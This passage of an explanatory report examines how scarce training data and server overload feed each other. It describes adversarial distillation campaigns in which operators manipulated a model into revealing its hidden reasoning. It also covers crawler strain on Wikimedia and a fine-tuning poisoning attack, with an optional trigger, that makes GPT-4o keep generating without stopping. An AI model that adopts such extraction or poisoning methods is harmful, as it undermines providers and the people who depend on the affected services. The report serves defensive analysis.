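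Limiting the number of objects is simpler and requires no retraining. But a high limit lets many false objects through, and a low one can discard detections of real people on a crowded street.

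## How do data shortage and overload feed each other?

Developers who lack training data often take it from other people's servers, which adds to the load on those servers. Overload can also make data scarcer, because site owners block crawlers and operators may lose records of what went wrong. The evidence is much stronger for some of these connections than for others.

### Copying another company's model

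In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Many uses are legitimate. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Black Forest Labs made smaller versions of its own image generator this way, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Distillation becomes adversarial when a developer copies a model without its owner's permission.

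OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning as readable text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), activity started at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

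OpenAI blames people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, for a "core cluster" of the activity, but doesn't know whether the rest was related. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI's post offers no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI declined to give more information "for security reasons". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave more detail in an earlier accusation against Moonshot, reporting that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That makes OpenAI's claim more plausible but can't show who ran the July campaign, and both accusers compete with Moonshot.

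The volume did not threaten a provider of OpenAI's size. At the July peak, users sent 16,000 prompts in two days, which is about one every 11 seconds, or four per user. A small operator might have had trouble, since Li and colleagues reported severe slowdowns on a 16-accelerator server at five hostile requests a minute. But those requests were designed to run as long as possible, and OpenAI has not published the length of the prompts it caught.

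Larger campaigns also look more like copying than overloading. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They describe the harm as the loss of proprietary capabilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if these had all come in one month, they would have averaged about six a second, while Meta's content-analysis system handles around 3,500. The provider may still lose money because, according to the agencies, distillers share premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

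A shortage of data is only part of the motive for distillation, which the agencies say also cuts the cost of computing and research and shortens development. But reasoning traces are scarce because the leading companies hide them, and forecasts of the supply of web text don't cover them. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI paper, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either full traces or the summaries and answers that users see. The copies trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After some further training by reinforcement learning, they kept their lead when allowed the most reasoning but fell behind when allowed less.

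### Crawlers that wear out their welcome

Developers also collect data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The clearest figures on the resulting load come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bandwidth for downloading images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve.

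Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than people do because they read more unpopular pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but requests for rarely read pages have to go to a central one. The two percentages imply that a bot's page view leads to about 3.4 times as many expensive requests as a person's.

This extra load leaves less room for surges of interest. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Human viewers caused the surge, but Mueller and colleagues say that the network should have handled it and that crawlers had used up some of its spare capacity.

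Small sites have fewer defences. In the forum thread *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, a user of a robotics wiki reports waiting 83 seconds for a page. According to the reply, the wiki was slow because crawlers were requesting the differences between successive versions of every page, which take a lot of computation to generate. Rate limits did little because the crawlers kept changing network addresses, so the site's operator tightened access.

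There is also good evidence that many sites now restrict crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three public training datasets, checking each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Sites whose robots.txt completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1% of the datasets' tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

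Server load may not have been the main reason for the restrictions. They rose sharply just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, and news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the increase. Among one dataset's largest sources, sites supplying 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, but sites supplying only 1.0% barred Google's search crawler. This suggests that many owners objected to AI companies using their work, although they also had a reason to allow search crawlers, because search engines send them visitors.

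The effect on supply is also uncertain. Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted even if it barred only one of the organisations, so most developers had lost access to less than the reported totals. Robots.txt is not legally binding, and a developer can keep using pages it collected earlier. For developers who respect the restrictions, the greatest loss is fresh news and discussion, which more text from company websites and online shops would not replace.

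In October 2026, Wikimedia reported a new load from OpenAI's agents, which had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries (summarised in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Wikimedia says this may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a database of facts. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

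An entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, gives stronger evidence about the cause of a 2026 overload of the same service. The rate of timeouts returned to normal once engineers blocked requests that matched a scraper's signature. The entry does not identify the scraper's owner. Wikimedia also has not shown that OpenAI's agents were gathering training data. They may have been looking up facts for other tasks, in which case a data shortage did not contribute to the load they caused.

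### One example that teaches a model not to stop

A language model learns when to stop from its training examples, so a mistake in a small fine-tuning dataset can make it keep writing for too long. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues asked seven models for very long outputs, such as the same word repeated thousands of times, but the outputs averaged less than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that the models rarely wrote more than the longest answers they had seen in fine-tuning.

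They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI accepted. Nine were ordinary, and the tenth was a repetitive answer as long as the model could produce. On 100 test requests to repeat something, the average output rose about 34-fold, from 489 tokens to the maximum of 16,384. The attack cost less than a dollar. On two sets of ordinary requests, the model's quality scores did not change and its answers were slightly shorter, so a developer who tested only everyday use would have missed the fault.

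However, the fault appeared only when a user asked for repetition, and poisoned examples of long articles or computer code did not produce very long outputs. Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who publishes a finished model. Such an attacker can hide the behaviour behind a trigger by using examples that lack the token marking the end of an answer. A faulty formatting script could in principle leave out the same token.

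The main attack always used ten examples, so the experiment doesn't show that small datasets are more vulnerable than large ones. The later backdoor experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues suggest that adding clean examples may not help. Because they tested different attacks, their results don't show how many clean examples would cancel out Gao's single bad one.

A small dataset is at least easy for a developer to check. Sorting ten examples by length would reveal a 16,384-token answer, and a short script can confirm that every example has an end token. An output cap limits the damage from anything these checks miss.

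### Detectors with few attacks to learn from

No outage from crafted prompts has been publicly confirmed, so researchers who build detectors have to write the attacks themselves or reuse one another's. The PD3F defence, for example, was tested in simulation against three published attacks. A detector may learn the habits of the few research teams that wrote the attacks, just as intrusion detectors learned the packet sizes of particular test networks.

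Artificial attacks can still be useful. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI trained its defences against distillation on attacks by its own testers and on outside researchers' attack logs. It then had six attacker models try to extract hidden reasoning. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra for reasoning from the previous turn of a conversation, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for the current turn. The tests did not measure overload, and a real attacker may use a method that none of the six models tried.

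OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks, so large providers have records of real distillation attempts, but outsiders see few of them. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies share intelligence to identify campaigns spread across several providers. Shared records of requests that use a lot of computation could also help train overload detectors, if companies can remove customers' private information.

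Overload could make the shortage worse if an operator cuts back on logging to save capacity. An operator might do this after an outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, which began with new monitoring software. If a server keeps a random 1% of its log entries during an overload and an attacker sends 50 very long requests, there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that the log will contain none of them. The operator could avoid this with little extra capacity by keeping a short record of every unusually long request and sampling only the rest.

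There is little public evidence that operators lose attack records this way. In a separate slowdown of the Wikidata Query Service, recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic. Engineers then searched the raw logs, which still contained the queries and the name each program reported. The case shows that an investigation can depend heavily on detailed logs, but it is not evidence that operators lose them.

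### When does it help to assess them together?

A sceptic could object that these are separate problems with separate owners, since a data team can't shorten a queue by labelling more frauds and adding servers won't help a detector learn about gift-card refunds. Even when the problems are connected, they often harm different organisations. For example, a developer is short of text, while Wikimedia pays for the traffic created by collecting it.

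This objection is right about most day-to-day decisions. If merchants send the bank longer attachments, the bank needs a size limit or more capacity, however much training data it has. OpenAI's July campaign required better account security and a software fix. Extra servers would not have helped, and an ordinary account quota would hardly have affected users who sent four prompts each.

Assessing data shortage and overload together can change how a website responds to crawlers. In the discussion below the post by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor called HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so developers who wanted the whole collection had no approved way to get it. HaeB also said that a plan to release image datasets stalled in 2024, partly because the foundation had difficulty hosting such large files. A team responsible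 only for server load would see reasons to block crawlers, but a team that also considered the supply of data might put more money into a bulk download.

A download might not reduce the load much, though. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material Wikimedia already offers in bulk, because companies prefer tools that work on any website. Slower access would not fully replace a download either. Wikimedia's 2025 policy asked programs to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, and at that speed, 144 million files averaging one megabyte each would take almost a year and a half.

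The data team and the team running the servers also need to work together on fine-tuning. A data team that checks only the quality of answers can approve a model that sometimes never stops generating, and the server team may then mistake the long outputs for an attack. Adding checks for output length and normal stopping to the acceptance test would take very little work.

The bank has the most reason to consider both problems when it enters a new country. Its fraud detector has few examples from there, so it will give more payments uncertain scores and pass them to the language model. That model normally receives 40 cases a second and has a load of 0.8. If the number of uncertain payments rises by 30%, it receives 52 a second and its load reaches 52 × 0.02 = 1.04, so the queue keeps growing. If the bank then approves payments without review, it also loses labelled examples from the new country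 that those reviews could have supplied. The bank could add capacity before it opens there, or limit the number of new customers until it has enough examples.
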